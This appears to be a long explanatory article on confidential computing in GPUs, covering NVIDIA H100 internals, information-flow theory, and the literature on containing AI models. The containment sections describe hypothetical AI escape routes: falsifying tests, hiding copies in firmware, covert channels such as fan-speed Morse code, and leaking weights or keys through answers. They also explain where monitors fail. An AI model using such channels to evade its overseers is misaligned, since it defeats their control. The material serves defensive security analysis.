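# Confidential computing on GPUs and the containment of AI models

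## Background: how a model runs on a GPU and what confidential computing adds

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running a program on a machine whose owner cannot read or alter the program's data. Chip makers first built it for central processors (CPUs), and NVIDIA has since extended it to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. Companies now use it to keep customers' questions private and to protect the models from theft.

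Confidential computing protects a workload (here an AI model and the software that serves it) from the host, which is the underlying machine with its operating system and administrators. Containment instead protects everyone else from the workload, by keeping the model from sending out information, or acting on outside systems, in ways its operators have not permitted. How much confidential computing hardware can help with containment depends on where data goes inside a server, and following a single request is enough to show this.

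### One request on an ordinary server

Suppose a lawyer pastes a contract into a chat assistant and asks for a summary. Before sending the text, the browser encrypts it, scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the data centre, software on a CPU decrypts the text into the server's main memory and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number.

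Those numbers then travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and the devices plugged into the machine. The GPU usually fetches them by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads and writes main memory without involving the CPU. It stores them in its own memory, which is in the same package as the processor and holds 80 gigabytes on a typical NVIDIA H100.

The model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed and that hold what the model has learned, are already in the GPU's memory. The server loaded them earlier from disk, through main memory and across the same PCIe link. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill a thousand gigabytes,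 more than twelve such H100s can hold. A large model therefore runs on many GPUs at once, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct link between GPUs.

The GPU combines the numbers that represent the contract with the model's weights, layer by layer, producing intermediate results called activations. For each token, it also stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to compute how later tokens relate to earlier ones. This key-value cache saves the GPU from reprocessing the whole contract for each new token of the summary. The GPU generates the summary one token at a time and sends each token over PCIe to the CPU, which turns it into text, encrypts it and sends it to the browser. When long conversations fill the GPU's memory, serving software can move part of the cache to main memory, a technique NVIDIA calls KV-cache offload.

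Cloud companies often rent one server to several customers. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the customers' operating systems, divides the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor allocates the memory and, on an ordinary machine, can also read it. So the contract and the model are exposed in several places, even if strong encryption protects them on the network and on disk.

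| Place | What lies there unencrypted | Who can get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Prompt, answer, weights during loading, any cache moved off the GPU | Hypervisor, host operating system, administrators, a thief who extracts the memory chips' contents |
| PCIe link | Everything copied between CPU and GPU | Anyone who can attach a recording device |
| GPU memory | Weights, activations, key-value cache | Host software with access to the GPU, for instance through debugging tools that dump memory |
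| NVLink | Activations and partial results passing between GPUs | Anyone who can tap the link |

Tapping PCIe doesn't require unusual equipment. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the bus analysers that engineers routinely fit between a host and a device to debug new chips. These analysers record all the traffic and display it in readable form.

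Homomorphic encryption would keep data encrypted even during computation, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI at the scale and speed required. That judgment is plausible, since AMD estimates that a model with trillions of weights needs trillions of computations and hundreds of billions of memory requests for each output token, and encryption would add to that. The GPU therefore has to work on unencrypted data, so it matters who else can reach that data during the computation.

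### What a trusted execution environment changes

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body at the Linux Foundation, gives the usual definition of confidential computing. It describes the field as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Data "in use" is data that a processor is working on, rather than data in storage or on a network, where encryption is already common.

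A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated place to run code. The Consortium expects it to give some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data inside, or change the code. These outsiders include other programs on the host, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, and anyone with physical access to the hardware.

The word "attested" entered the definition in November 2022. A distant customer cannot see whether a TEE exists, so attestation provides evidence using hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of any amount of data that changes if the data changes. A signature is a tag that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The hardware hashes the software it loads (the result is a measurement) and signs a report of the measurements, which the customer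 checks before sending anything secret. The document containing the definition still lists attestability as a feature that a TEE may or may not have, so a vendor's use of the term does not guarantee that its product supports attestation.

Confidential computing puts its safeguards in hardware because whoever controls one layer of a computer can subvert the layers above it. For example, a safeguard in the operating system can't protect against someone who controls the hypervisor. Putting the safeguard in the chip removes the host operating system, the hypervisor and the provider's staff from the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

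The trusted computing base still includes the GPU's firmware, most of which outsiders cannot inspect, and the virtual machine that holds the serving software. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the H100 from IBM Research and Ohio State University, that this virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into it therefore defeats the GPU's protection as well.

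A threat model states which attackers a design should withstand and which it leaves aside. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for the H100, the attacker may control the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, tamper with traffic on the PCIe link, install different firmware on the GPU, or remove the card from the machine. The model excludes denial of service, since a host can always switch the machine off, and sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring. The Consortium also sets a limited goal, which is to ensure that attacks by a machine's operator are not "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that a state may judge viability differently from a criminal.

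When these protections are switched on, the GPU runs in confidential GPU mode. The serving software runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory with a key unique to that CVM. The GPU cannot read this memory directly, so software in the CVM encrypts the tokens of the lawyer's contract and places them in a staging buffer, which is shared memory that the host can see. The GPU copies the encrypted tokens from the buffer and decrypts them inside its protected region, the part of its memory that the host cannot reach. The model's weights reach the GPU the same way.

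From that point the arithmetic runs on plain data, as before. Nertney and Mandakolathur present this as a selling point, because customers' existing code should run without changes. It also means that the hardware does not change the model's behaviour. With the same software and network connections, a model can send out whatever it could have sent from an unprotected machine.

### Who fears whom

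Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the people involved into a model owner, who built or adapted the model; a data owner, such as the lawyer; and a service provider, who runs the machines. A company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both the model owner and the service provider.

The worst case for the model owner is theft of the weights, because a thief with the right hardware could run the model anywhere. The thief might be one of the provider's administrators or an intruder who has taken over the host. A user could also try to reconstruct the model from its answers, which encrypted memory does not prevent. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to seal the weights from the start of training so that even its own staff cannot read them directly.

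The provider might read the data owner's contract in memory, and the model owner's software might log it. Isolation from the host protects against the provider. To protect against the model owner's software, the data owner must be able to verify which software is running and audit where it sends the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that without such an audit, the data owner still has to trust the model owner.

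In their account, the provider mainly wants to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that the provider fears a customer's workload may contain malicious code, try to gain privileges it should not have, or break out into the host.

This fear is the closest to containment, and confidential computing does the least to address it. NVIDIA presents the technology as an answer to all of this mistrust, but the protections it lists all guard the workload's data, weights and software against the host. The provider's protection comes from running each workload in its own virtual machine, which clouds did long before confidential computing. The new hardware keeps the host out of that virtual machine, so the provider can no longer search a customer's memory for signs of an attack.

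### From CPU enclaves to protected racks

The first widely known designs, such as Intel's SGX, protected single programs. SGX sets aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave, for one process, and developers generally had to rework their software to use it. AMD's SEV, introduced in 2016, and later Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run largely unchanged. AMD's later version, SEV-SNP, adds defences against a host that tampers with memory. All of these protect data only within the CPU and its memory. That was tolerable for disks and network cards, which can carry encrypted data without decrypting it, but a GPU has to compute on the data it receives.

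Researchers outside the GPU industry tried to close the gap. In 2018, Graviton proposed changes to the GPU's command processor, the part that accepts work from the CPU. Because NVIDIA's hardware was proprietary, the researchers could test the idea only by emulation. HIX, in 2019, changed the connection between CPU and GPU but left both PCIe and GPU memory exposed to hardware attacks. Two designs from 2023, SAGE and Honeycomb, required no new hardware. SAGE used an SGX enclave to verify the state of the GPU, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs before they loaded. According to Gu and colleagues, who recount this history, the main difficulty is that only the manufacturer can change a commercial GPU.

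NVIDIA's H100, part of its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU to support confidential computing. According to the company's white paper, early access began in July 2023 and general access in February 2024. The H100 depends on a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which means one with AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption of NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs in one CVM.

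Rubin, the current generation, enlarges the protected area from a server to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as in full production, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single TEE and encrypts the links among them. Part of the change is the Vera CPU, which supports confidential computing, unlike its predecessor Grace, the CPU in NVIDIA's Blackwell racks. The larger protected area can hold a model with a trillion weights, which at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. That is too much for the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s, but 72 Rubin GPUs have more than 20,000 gigabytes, at 288 each.

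NVIDIA now sells confidential computing for virtual machines, for containers (packaged applications that share a cluster of servers), and for "bare metal", where one customer has the entire machine. It aims the bare-metal version at AI labs that want to run their models on other companies' premises without having to trust the infrastructure provider.

AMD followed with the Instinct MI455X, which launched on 23 July 2026, according to AMD's product page. According to its white paper, the chip has a TEE and can encrypt the links that join up to 72 GPUs. The link encryption is optional, so customers have to make sure it is on. The matching rack, Helios, is a reference design for other manufacturers to build from, and AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* puts volume deployments in the second half of 2026.

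Google already rents out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. It also makes its own accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and since the sixth generation it has run its Private AI Compute service on a hardened TPU platform with security properties it calls "comparable to a typical TEE". In November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx, a system for outside customers that is meant to protect data and weights during processing. Infobae's *Google presenta las nuevas TPU 8tx y 8i Max* (2026) reported that Amin Vahdat, who heads Google's AI infrastructure, attributed the demand to customers under strict regulation.

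The 8tx uses the same silicon as Google's existing training chip, the TPU 8t. Its host processors are AMD EPYC instead of Google's Arm-based ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Google's confidential GPU machines use EPYC processors of the same generation with SEV, which may well be why Google switched. Google gave no specifications, prices or shipping dates at the announcement, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the system as "coming soon".

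## Confidentiality and confinement: two ways to control the flow of information

The hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Google keeps a workload's data away from the host. Preventing the workload from leaking that data is a separate problem, which computer scientists defined in the 1970s, long before anyone sold a trusted execution environment (TEE). Their definitions show which part of containment the hardware can provide.

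### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on the customer's own data. Existing systems could already stop the service from reading files that the customer had not opened to it, but the service could still do its job badly or leak the customer's data to its owner. Faulty results would at least give the customer evidence of the problem, while a leak would generally leave no sign. Confinement means preventing a program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller.

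Lampson wanted rules that would hold for any program, including one written to leak data. In some of his examples, the service leaks data directly, by writing it into its owner's directory or sending the owner a message. Other leaks are harder to spot. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in the amount. Two programs can also signal through a file lock. One holds a file open or leaves it free, and the other tests whether it is free, learning one bit each time. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the processor while another program measures the changes in the machine's speed. Noise makes this last method slower, but it still works with a suitable code.

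Lampson sorted these leaks by the channel they use. Storage channels are places, such as files and locks, that the service can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information out. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. On an AI server, a log file is a storage channel, the answer to the user is a legitimate channel, and the time the answer takes can be a covert channel.

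A program is confined if it cannot call any other program. Lampson called this total isolation and thought it impractical, since even a request to the operating system can leak information. He therefore allowed calls to a trusted supervisor and required any untrusted program that the confined program calls to be confined too. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", in which the caller decides in advance what goes into them. For example, a customer can work out the bill beforehand from a published price list, and the supervisor can slow the program down to a fixed pace. Enforcing this may take many resources, so Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels completely would reduce performance unreasonably, whereas storage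 and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead.

Lipner's conclusion about legitimate channels does not apply to a chat assistant. Masking the assistant's answer would require the customer to work it out in advance, and a customer who could do that would not need the model. The answer is therefore a wide channel that masking cannot close.

### Permitted flows and noninterference

Access control restricts who may open a file. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, addressed where the information may go afterwards. Her model assigns every file, variable and user to a security class and defines the allowed flows from one class to another. The simplest version has two classes, confidential and unconfidential, and nothing may flow from the first to the second. A result computed from several inputs belongs to the lowest class that all the inputs may flow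 into. If a report draws on both medical and financial records, it may go only to places cleared for both. Classes with this structure form a mathematical lattice.

Information can flow even when a program copies nothing. Suppose *b* starts at 1, and the program contains the line "if *a* = 0 then set *b* to 0". Anyone who later sees that *b* is still 1 knows that *a* was not 0, although the program never changed *b*. Denning called this an implicit flow. A model's refusal or silence can carry information in the same way.

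Under Denning's rule, a language model's whole answer takes on the combined class of everything the model has read, because each token can depend on everything in the model's context. Denning and Denning showed in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* how a compiler could prove that a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input. Such a check would nearly always fail for a language model that reads both confidential and nonconfidential input, so it is more practical to control what the model reads.

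Blocking forbidden flows while a program runs creates a further leak. Denning pointed out that a program with access to a secret number can attempt exactly that many violations, and its owner can then learn the number by counting the blocked attempts in the log. She left covert channels out of her model.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what an observer sees. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands, delete those of the first group, and run the sequence again. The second group's outputs must come out the same. For a single deterministic program with a secret input *s* and a public input *p*, noninterference becomes:

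**Out(s₁, p) = Out(s₂, p), for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and every public input p**

Here *Out* is everything the unauthorised observer can see. If the observer has a clock, *Out* includes the time the program takes.

The formula compares two runs, so nobody can tell from a log of one run whether a program satisfies it. For example, an answer of "yes" leaks information about the secret if a different secret would have produced "no", but the log records only the "yes". *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes more generally that security properties cannot be captured by outlawing certain behaviours. Checking messages one at a time can enforce rules about their content, but it cannot establish noninterference.

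Goguen and Meseguer's policies can also describe a monitor, which is hard to do with Denning's lattice. In the lattice, if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. If A is a model, B a monitor and C the internet, the model could then write to the internet directly. Goguen and Meseguer dropped that assumption. Their "channel control" policy lets two groups communicate only through a named channel. Deleting every command outside the channel must not change what the other group sees. A monitor can then be the only permitted route, and whatever it releases is a declassification, a deliberate exception to the rule that blocks everything else.

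### Counting the bits

Noninterference is too strict for most useful programs. For example, a summary of a contract has to depend on the contract. Declassification can be too loose, because a policy that permits release through some mechanism may not limit how much information it releases. *Belief in Information Flow* describes policies between these two, such as "at most k bits leak per execution of the program".

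To count the bits, treat the program as a communication channel from the secret *S* to the output *O*. Entropy, written H, measures an observer's uncertainty about a value in bits; a random 32-bit number has 32 bits of it. Leakage is the mutual information between secret and output:

**I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)**

Course slides from Aarhus University (2025) put this in words as initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty. Anyone who can calculate this quantity can also decide whether a program satisfies noninterference, as *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) notes. There is also a simple upper limit, where *N* is the number of outputs the observer can tell apart:

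**I(S; O) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ N**

The first step holds because mutual information is the same in both directions, so it equals H(O) − H(O | S), which cannot exceed H(O). The second holds because a value with *N* possibilities has at most log₂ *N* bits of entropy, and reaches that maximum only when all of them are equally likely. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the limit and adds that a program reaches it only if the secret also fully determines the output. In a worked example in *NIFuzz* (2025), a program with four possible outputs can leak log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

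Mutual information can mislead because it is an average. A program that prints an entire cryptographic key in one run out of eight leaks roughly an eighth of the key on average, but a thief who sees that run gets the whole key. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) questioned the measure on the ground that a theory of leakage has to give suitable security guarantees. Meng and Smith instead measure how much easier the secret becomes to guess in one try. For deterministic programs, the maximum leakage on their measure also depends only on the number of possible outputs.

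The limit gives a rough idea of what restricting output can protect. In a 500-token answer drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most 16.6 bits and the whole answer at most about 8,300 bits, or one kilobyte. Sending a trillion one-byte weights uncompressed would take nearly a billion such answers, while a 256-bit encryption key would fit in 16 tokens. Limiting the volume of output can therefore make stealing a large model's weights through its answers very slow, but it does little to protect passwords and keys.

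### The sealed room

Imagine a translator who works in a sealed room in someone else's building. The landlord cannot see in or open the door. A certificate on the door, which the landlord cannot forge, shows who is inside. Clients put their papers in locked boxes that only the translator can open and push the boxes through a slot. The translator returns the work in boxes that only the client can open.

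If the translator is honest, the clients have confidentiality, because the landlord can count the boxes but cannot read the papers. They also have integrity, because the landlord cannot alter the papers or put a different translator in the room. They do not have availability, the assurance of getting the service when they need it, because the landlord can block the slot or cut off the electricity.

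A TEE involves roughly the same trade-off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that cloud operators who cannot see inside a service can typically still shut it down, duplicate it or reconfigure it through a set of administration interfaces called the "control plane".

Suppose the translator in the room is dishonest and everything else is the same. The certificate is still accurate, because it identifies the translator but doesn't vouch for the translator's intentions. The translator can copy a client's papers into a box addressed to a rival, and the landlord will carry the box without being able to look inside. A rule that boxes may go only to clients doesn't help much if the rival becomes a client. The translator could also leak information one bit at a time by choosing between two synonyms, or mistranslate a clause so that the client signs a ruinous contract. The walls, still intact, hide what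 the translator is doing from the landlord. The landlord's power to cut off the electricity, which was a weakness when the translator was honest, is now a useful safeguard.

Confinement is the property missing from the second room. A TEE doesn't supply it, because the threat model of confidential computing places the attacker outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do require that the program in the TEE "must not leak the decrypted weights through the available communication interface". The hardware does not enforce this requirement, so the parties have to check it by auditing the program's source code. (They also speak of "containment", but they mean keeping data inside the boundary.)

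An audit can work for a small program that loads and runs a model, but it works much less well for the model itself. Although attestation can show that the server has loaded a particular file of weights, nobody can read a trillion weights and predict what the model will do with every prompt. Even without malice, a model may cause harm because of a fault from training or because it follows instructions that someone has hidden in a document.

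The obvious remedy is a clerk, representing a monitor, who reads everything the translator wants to send before the box is locked. If the clerk works in the corridor, the clients have to trust one more person with their papers. Putting the clerk inside the room keeps the papers private, but the clerk then sits next to a hostile translator, and the clients need the certificate to cover the clerk too. A TEE can help with that certificate and perhaps provide a second locked room for the clerk, but someone still has to decide what the clerk should stop.

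### What goes in and what comes out

Containment has to control what flows into a model as well as what flows out. Incoming information can help the model cheat on a test or attack its surroundings, while outgoing information and commands can do damage directly.

| Flow | Direction | What a TEE does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' data | Into the model | Keeps the host from reading it; does not separate users who share one workload |
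| Answers to a test | Into the model | Nothing, once someone has placed them within the model's reach |
| Facts about its surroundings | Into the model | Little; software inside can request an attestation report describing its own environment |
| Weights | Out | Stops the host from taking them, but not the workload from sending them |
| User data | Out | The same |
| Messages to people or other programs | Out | Can hide them from the host |
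| Actions, such as running a command on another system | Out | Nothing |

Noninterference can describe the flows into the model if we treat the model as the unauthorised observer. Changing the answer key to a test should then change nothing that the model receives. It is easy to violate this requirement by mistake, for instance by leaving the key in a folder that the model's tools can open.

For weights and user data, the harm comes from the wrong people learning them, so the leakage formula applies directly. But the formula can miss the harm done by messages and actions. A program that always sends the same command to delete a database has only one possible output, so it leaks log₂ 1 = 0 bits and satisfies noninterference, but it still destroys the database. Containing an AI model therefore takes more than confinement in Lampson's sense, because someone also has to judge what each permitted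 message will do.

### How confinement came to AI

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the problem to AI and named it the Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem. He proposed a protocol meant to let people benefit from a superintelligent system while delaying possible harm. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considered an "oracle", a confined AI that can only answer questions. It judged oracles safer than AIs free to act, but warned that their answers, the channel operators choose to leave open, could still set traps, manipulate people or make them dependent.

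In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy brought the discussion closer to practical computer security. They began with the problem of testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. A careful laboratory would test an AGI before using it, but the testing might itself be unsafe. In slides for a talk of the same name, Babcock defined a container as a computing environment that enforces certain guarantees: it runs only the intended code, has no unexpected inputs or outputs, keeps accurate logs, and can be reset securely.

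The three returned to the subject in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They worried that an unsafe AGI might falsify its tests, hide dormant copies of itself in device firmware, or break into computers on the internet. They used "containment" to mean the barriers against such actions. They saw it as a way to develop and test systems that would eventually be safe without it, not as a long-term solution.

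They thought that disconnecting the machine from the internet, or "airgapping" it, would not be enough, because that does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from tampering. Their threat model also covered information reaching the AGI, since manuals for the machine, books on psychology and personal details about the researchers could all help it escape. They thought such information would be easier to hide than ordinary secrets, because researchers control everything a contained AGI learns from. That assumption no longer fits current practice, because developers now train language models on enormous collections of public text. The 2017 guidelines already acknowledged that an AI meant to learn human values needs information about people, which it could also use to manipulate them.

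Babcock and colleagues ranked containment measures by how much they burden researchers. "Light" containment includes firewalls and ordinary virtual machines. "Medium" containment adds a modest burden and includes specialised hardware, so a confidential GPU would probably belong in this category. "Heavy" containment requires strong theoretical grounds for believing that even a superintelligence could not escape. One example is to let the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions and to shuffle the answers before anyone sees them. This applies the limit on bits directly, but it removes most of what makes a model useful.

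They singled out GPUs as a weak point. A GPU's driver, the software through which other programs control it, is very complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware, so it gives an attacker many openings. Babcock's slides quote a former NVIDIA driver developer who estimated that the layers dealing with the hardware contain one to two million lines of code. Confidential GPU mode runs the driver inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM), which shields the driver from the host but not from the model's software if that runs in the same CVM.

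*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) later argued that attempts to contain a superintelligence must fail. It relied on computability theory, which shows that no procedure can correctly predict the behaviour of every possible program. If containing a superintelligence requires predicting whether it will do harm, strict containment is impossible.

The argument holds for a monitor that must allow every harmless action and stop every harmful one, but a monitor can instead refuse any action it cannot show to be safe. Lampson's total isolation confines every program without having to predict what any of them will do. Denning, faced with a similar proof that it may be undecidable whether an access right will leak, looked for restrictions that would make security easy to decide. Such restrictions also block harmless and useful behaviour.

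### An argument for containment

Lampson's trusted supervisor, Goguen and Meseguer's controlled channel and the clerk in the sealed room all suggest the same design, with the model behind a wall and a monitor at the only opening. The case that this design contains a model has five premises:

1. The model computes only inside the protected environment.
2. Every way across the boundary is known and passes through a monitor.
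3. The monitor is the software that its operators believe it to be.
4. Neither the model nor an outsider can subvert the monitor.
5. What the monitor lets through is acceptable.

Therefore, the model is contained.

All five must be true at once. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 59 per cent. Babcock and colleagues recommended several dissimilar barriers so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole container.

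The first premise fails if a thief, or the model itself, copies the weights to another machine, where none of the confinement measures apply. Encrypting the weights and controlling the release of their keys make this harder. The hardware helps most clearly with the third premise, through attestation, although attestation cannot show that the software is free of bugs.

The second premise is harder to establish. Lampson doubted there would be "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and a GPU server is far more complex than the machines he was considering. Covert channels also tend to bypass the monitor. In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy describes an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

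Whether the fourth premise holds depends on where the monitor runs. A monitor on the host is exposed to the administrators and intruders that confidential computing is designed to keep out. Running it inside the CVM hides it from them, but it may then share memory and privileges with the software that serves the model.

The fifth premise is a judgement about consequences, and no property of the hardware can make it true. Even if the monitor lets through only a single bit, that bit can be a harmful answer, such as a wrong "yes" when engineers ask a model whether a bridge is safe.

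## The protected region inside the GPU

The argument for containment assumes that the model computes only inside the protected environment. On an NVIDIA H100, most of that computing happens in the protected region of the GPU's memory. Several small processors on the chip create and guard this region, and NVIDIA publishes little about them. When a user asked on the company's developer forum how two of them work, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that these were internal names for "silicon primitives", which NVIDIA does not document further.

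Gu and colleagues therefore reconstructed the design from the outside. Parts of NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the confidential virtual machine (CVM), are open source, so they added code to record the driver's exchanges with the chip. To observe the closed parts, they loaded modified versions of the libraries that those parts call. They then compared the recordings with NVIDIA's talks and patents. Their test machine was an AMD server with a single H100 attached to the CVM. With this method they could see which messages go to which part of the chip, but they had to infer some of what the chip does with them.

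### The engines and the evidence for them

An engine, in NVIDIA's usage, is a unit of the GPU with a job of its own. Five kinds matter for confidential GPU mode.

| Engine | Job in confidential GPU mode | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the firmware of the GSP | Open driver code; a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the CVM | Open driver code |
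| SEC2, the "secure processor" | Creates the protected region, signs attestation reports, checks signed commands, wipes freed memory | Patents for the first two jobs; driver code for the others |
| Copy engines | Move data into and out of the protected region | Driver code and patents |
| Compute engines | Run GPU programs, including the model's arithmetic | NVIDIA's talks and patents |

According to Gu and colleagues, the NVIDIA and Microsoft talk *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) identifies the FSP as the engine that switches on confidential mode and produces attestation reports, while NVIDIA's patents identify it as SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that the work moved from one engine to the other as the design developed. They consider the difference harmless because both engines are inside the trusted part of the chip.

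Patents are an uncertain guide to actual products because they also cover what a company might build. NVIDIA's 2023 patent application, *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection*, qualifies most of its statements with "in at least one embodiment". One passage describes the secure processor encrypting data leaving the GPU, but Gu and colleagues found that SEC2 on the H100 can only decrypt. The driver sets up keys for data going to SEC2 but none for data coming back.

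### Secure boot

An attacker who controls the host can install different firmware on the card. The GPU therefore starts in stages, and each stage checks a digital signature on the next one before running it. On boards that have one, a separate Microchip controller checks the FSP's firmware, and so does boot code built permanently into the FSP. The driver in the CVM then brings up the GSP:

1. The driver unpacks two programs for the GSP, a loader and a resource manager, and places them in unprotected memory.
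2. It sends the FSP the loader's address, together with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader and checks the signature.
4. The loader copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory and checks it in turn.
5. The loader starts the resource manager, and the GSP agrees encryption keys with the driver.

The FSP copies the loader before checking it. If it checked the original in unprotected memory instead, the host, which can alter that memory, could swap in another program after the check succeeded. Once the firmware is loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

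A valid signature proves that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but the firmware may still have bugs. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so an attacker could try to load it in place of the current one. NVIDIA says it defends against such "rollback" attacks, and Hopper GPUs support revocation, which lets the company withdraw approval from a faulty version.

It is less clear how SEC2 starts. According to the NVIDIA engineer's post, the GSP starts it, but this happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell GPUs, SEC2 can start the GSP instead. Findings about the H100's internals may therefore not hold for its successors.

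### Creating the region

The untrusted host decides whether the GPU runs in confidential mode. It writes the setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the setting takes effect only at the next reset. A reset erases the GPU's memory and keys, so the host cannot switch off the protection to read data from a running session. The host could leave the protection off from the beginning, but a customer who checks the attestation report will see which mode the GPU is in.

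The report also shows a third mode, meant for developers. It turns on the performance counters, which confidential mode disables because they could reveal what a program is doing. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud write that this mode turns the protections off, while Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encryption stays on. Either way, customers should not send secrets to a GPU in developer mode.

During a reset, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and state, sets up a firewall, and then enables the PCIe link. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the PCIe windows into the GPU stay blocked until the wiping is complete, whichever mode the GPU is about to enter. The host therefore cannot read data left by the previous customer.

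Most of the GPU's memory becomes part of the protected region. NVIDIA's patent application gives 95 per cent as an example, which would leave 4 of an H100's 80 gigabytes outside. The GPU uses the rest for encrypted commands and for encrypted data arriving from other GPUs.

### The firewall and the register scan

A GPU appears to the CPU as several ranges of addresses. On an ordinary machine, host software can use these addresses to inspect the GPU's memory and to read or change its registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings and status. In confidential mode, the PCIe firewall blocks access to the whole protected region and most of the registers. A second firewall blocks access from other GPUs connected by NVLink. The GPU also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port, and reports only the card's general health to the server's remote-management controller.

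A few registers have to stay open so that the host can manage the card. To find out how many, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that simulates an attacker on the host. It read the H100's entire 16-megabyte main register space four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
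|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

About 333,000 locations returned a value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode, a drop of more than 99 per cent. The firewall therefore hides nearly everything the host could read before. The 99.78 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, though, because most of the space returned only errors or zeros to begin with.

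The scan does not show whether the host's remaining access is safe. NVIDIA does not publish what most of the registers do, so the 1,042 readable ones might contain harmless housekeeping data or something an attacker could use. A location that returns zero may be blocked, but it may also be unused or contain an actual zero. The program did not test writes, so a register that returns zero might still accept one, and a host that can change the GPU's settings is more dangerous than one that can only read them. Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain what the readable registers do and why the host needs them.

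### A rule that resembles confinement

The firewall blocks access to the region from outside, and a separate rule limits what programs on the GPU can send out of it. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, it cannot use any memory outside it. The GPU checks the address in each of the engine's memory requests and raises a fault if the address is outside the region. To move data out, a GPU program has to use a copy engine, which encrypts whatever leaves the region.

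NVIDIA's graphics chips already protected films in a similar way. The chip keeps the decoded pictures in a special area of memory. Any engine that reads from this area, except the one that drives the display, faults if it tries to write anywhere else.

This rule comes closer than anything else in the H100 to confinement in Lampson's sense. It also works much like Denning's lattice, because an engine that has handled protected data counts as protected from then on. The hardware can enforce the rule without analyzing the program or relying on it to behave correctly.

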